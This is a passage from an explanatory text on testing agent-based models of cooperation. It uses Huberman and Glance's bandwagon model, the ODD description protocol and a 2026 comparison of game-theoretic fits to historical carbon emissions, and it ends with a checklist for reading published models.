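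Each new parameter multiplies the number of combinations to test, so it helps to work out beforehand which parameters act together. Huberman and Glance's bandwagon model has seven: n, b, c, H, α, p and τ. Four of them, b, c, H and α, affect an agent's decision only through E_crit, so with time measured in units of 1/α, the model's behaviour depends only on n, E_crit, p and ατ. Without delay, a modeller can study all groups of 12 by varying only p and the number of contributions an agent must see, which has to be a whole number apart from ties. A sweep of H in steps of 1 would repeat identical rules in several runs and could still miss the jump at 9.5.

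### Swapping the belief function

A modeller chooses the form of the equations as well as the parameter values. In Huberman and Glance's model, the most important such choice is the expectation function, E(f). They claim that other functions give similar dynamics if people believe their influence keeps rising with the fraction cooperating, f. To test this, one can replace E(f) = f with two other functions that rise from 0 to 1. With f², agents think they have little influence until most of the group cooperates, whereas with √f they think they have considerable influence even when only a small fraction cooperates.

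The table uses the earlier values, H = 50, b = 2.5, c = 1 and α = 1, and errors are too rare to shift the curves.

| Belief | Largest group where cooperation is the only stable state | Largest group where it is the long-run state | Largest group where it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| f² | 5 | 21 | 77 |
| f | 9 | 39 | 77 |
| √f | 19 | 55 | 77 |

The claim holds for the kinds of behaviour that occur, since all three functions give the same four ranges of group size in the same order. The upper limit is always 77 because each function equals 1 when everyone cooperates. The other two boundaries differ a lot between functions, so the advice to keep a group below 40 if it is to recover from defection depends on assuming a linear function, which nobody has confirmed by measurement.

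Changing the function can determine whether a particular group sustains cooperation. In the merged group of 12, f² raises the threshold for cooperating to ten observed contributions, and cooperation collapses after about seven time units. With √f the threshold falls to six, and cooperation becomes the long-run state. In Huberman and Glance's main experiment, cooperation lasts for thousands of steps before giving way, but this result depends on using a function close to the one they chose.

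Huberman and Glance added opportunistic expectations, which differ in shape from all three functions and can make cooperation oscillate when people act on old information. A modeller who doesn't know what people believe should therefore try functions of different shapes as well as different slopes.

### Writing the model down

Many of these problems are easier to find if authors describe their models in a standard way. In 2006, Volker Grimm and a large group of other ecologists published an outline for doing this, called the ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol, which they later revised.

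The overview states the model's purpose, lists the kinds of agents and their variables, and gives the order of events. The design concepts include what the agents can sense, what they try to predict and where the model uses randomness. The details give the starting state, any outside data and each rule in full.

Anyone who filled in this outline for the merged group of 12 would have to answer several questions that Huberman and Glance leave open:

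- Does an error last for one reading, or until the agent reconsiders?
- What do agents see just after the merger, when their information dates from before it?
- How does the program recognise a tie, given that a computer rounds two-thirds?
- How many agents must be defecting before a run counts as a collapse?

The answer to the first question alone can change the average wait by a factor of eight. Even a complete description doesn't guarantee that the program follows it, so authors should publish the program too.

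### Looking for rivals that fit equally well

A model can pass all these tests and still give the wrong explanation, because a different model may fit the same facts. For example, Shank and colleagues' data on group size fit both an explanation based on beliefs about influence and one based on concern for others' payoffs. Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss (2026) compared rival models more systematically in *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene*, asking which social dilemma best explains the world's carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2022.

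The models have two agents, each representing a large bloc of emitters. Each agent has a probability of defecting, which rises when defection has the higher payoff. Total emissions are proportional to the sum of the two probabilities. The payoffs depend on greed, which is what an agent gains by defecting when the other cooperates, and fear, which is the loss it avoids by defecting when the other defects.

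| Game | Greed | Fear | Fit with two identical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Positive | Positive | 151.70 |
| Chicken | Positive | Negative | 151.68 |
| Stag Hunt | Negative | Positive | −45.39 |
| Harmony | Negative | Negative | −268.13 |

The last column shows how well each model predicts a year left out of the fitting, and higher is better. The prisoner's dilemma and Chicken score almost the same, even though an agent whose opponent defects does better by cooperating in Chicken and by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

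The tie is easy to understand from the payoffs. An agent's advantage from defecting is

greed × (chance that the other cooperates) + fear × (chance that the other defects).

When defection is rare, the second term is close to zero, so the sign of fear hardly matters. Defection is still fairly rare today in the fitted Chicken model. At the average estimates, a full unit of defection produces about 116 billion tonnes of emissions a year in Chicken, compared with 37 billion in the prisoner's dilemma. Present emissions of about 40 billion tonnes therefore imply that each agent defects with a probability of 0.17 in Chicken and 0.55 in the prisoner's dilemma. The emissions record is consistent with either rare defection that pollutes heavily or frequent defection that pollutes less.

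When Banihashemi and colleagues let the two agents differ, the prisoner's dilemma scored 158.5 and received 99 per cent of the weight in a comparison that included no Chicken models. The fitting procedure for Chicken with different agents had found two solutions instead of one, and these scored 159.3 and 199.2 when fitted separately. They left both out because they had used the failed fit to narrow the range of parameters, which inflates the scores. That is a fair reason not to declare Chicken the winner, but the 99 per cent is no evidence against Chicken because the comparison didn't include it.

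They conclude that climate change is a free-riding problem rather than a coordination failure, since greed is positive in both games that fit. But the Stag Hunt and Harmony fit poorly partly because of how the models are set up. The models treat low emissions in 1850 as near-universal cooperation and keep the amount of carbon per unit of defection constant. Greed is negative in these two games, so agents who start out cooperating have no reason to stop, and emissions cannot rise much. The models therefore exclude the possibility that the world failed to coordinate from the beginning and that its emissions grew because its economy did.

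They also changed each parameter by 20 per cent to test its effect on projected emissions from 2023 to 2100. Changing the larger emitter's learning rate altered total emissions by up to 32 per cent, compared with up to 26 per cent for its greed and 1 per cent for its fear. However, when defection is rare, its growth depends on the learning rate multiplied by greed, so a slow learner with strong greed and a fast learner with weak greed produce much the same history. Changing one parameter at a time cannot show that one can offset the other in this way.

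Separate emissions figures for the two blocs would be a better way to choose between the games, because both agents move towards full defection in the fitted prisoner's dilemma, while the smaller emitter turns back towards cooperation in both versions of Chicken. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest using such data in future work. They offer their program only on request, which makes it harder for others to run this test.

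### A checklist for reading a published model

1. Find out who updates when, and how old their information is. Look for a test with different timing, including something between one at a time and all at once.
2. Work out whether any agent is at or near a tie. If so, expect reported times and percentages to change when a parameter moves slightly.
3. Check how many runs the authors made, how long the runs were and how much the results varied.
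4. See whether anyone has rebuilt the program, and whether it gives the right answer in a case that one can calculate exactly.
5. Look for a sweep that varies the payoffs along with everything else.
6. Ask which results remain when the belief function has a different shape.
7. Look for a rival model that the authors fitted to the same data on equal terms, and for an observation that would tell the two apart.
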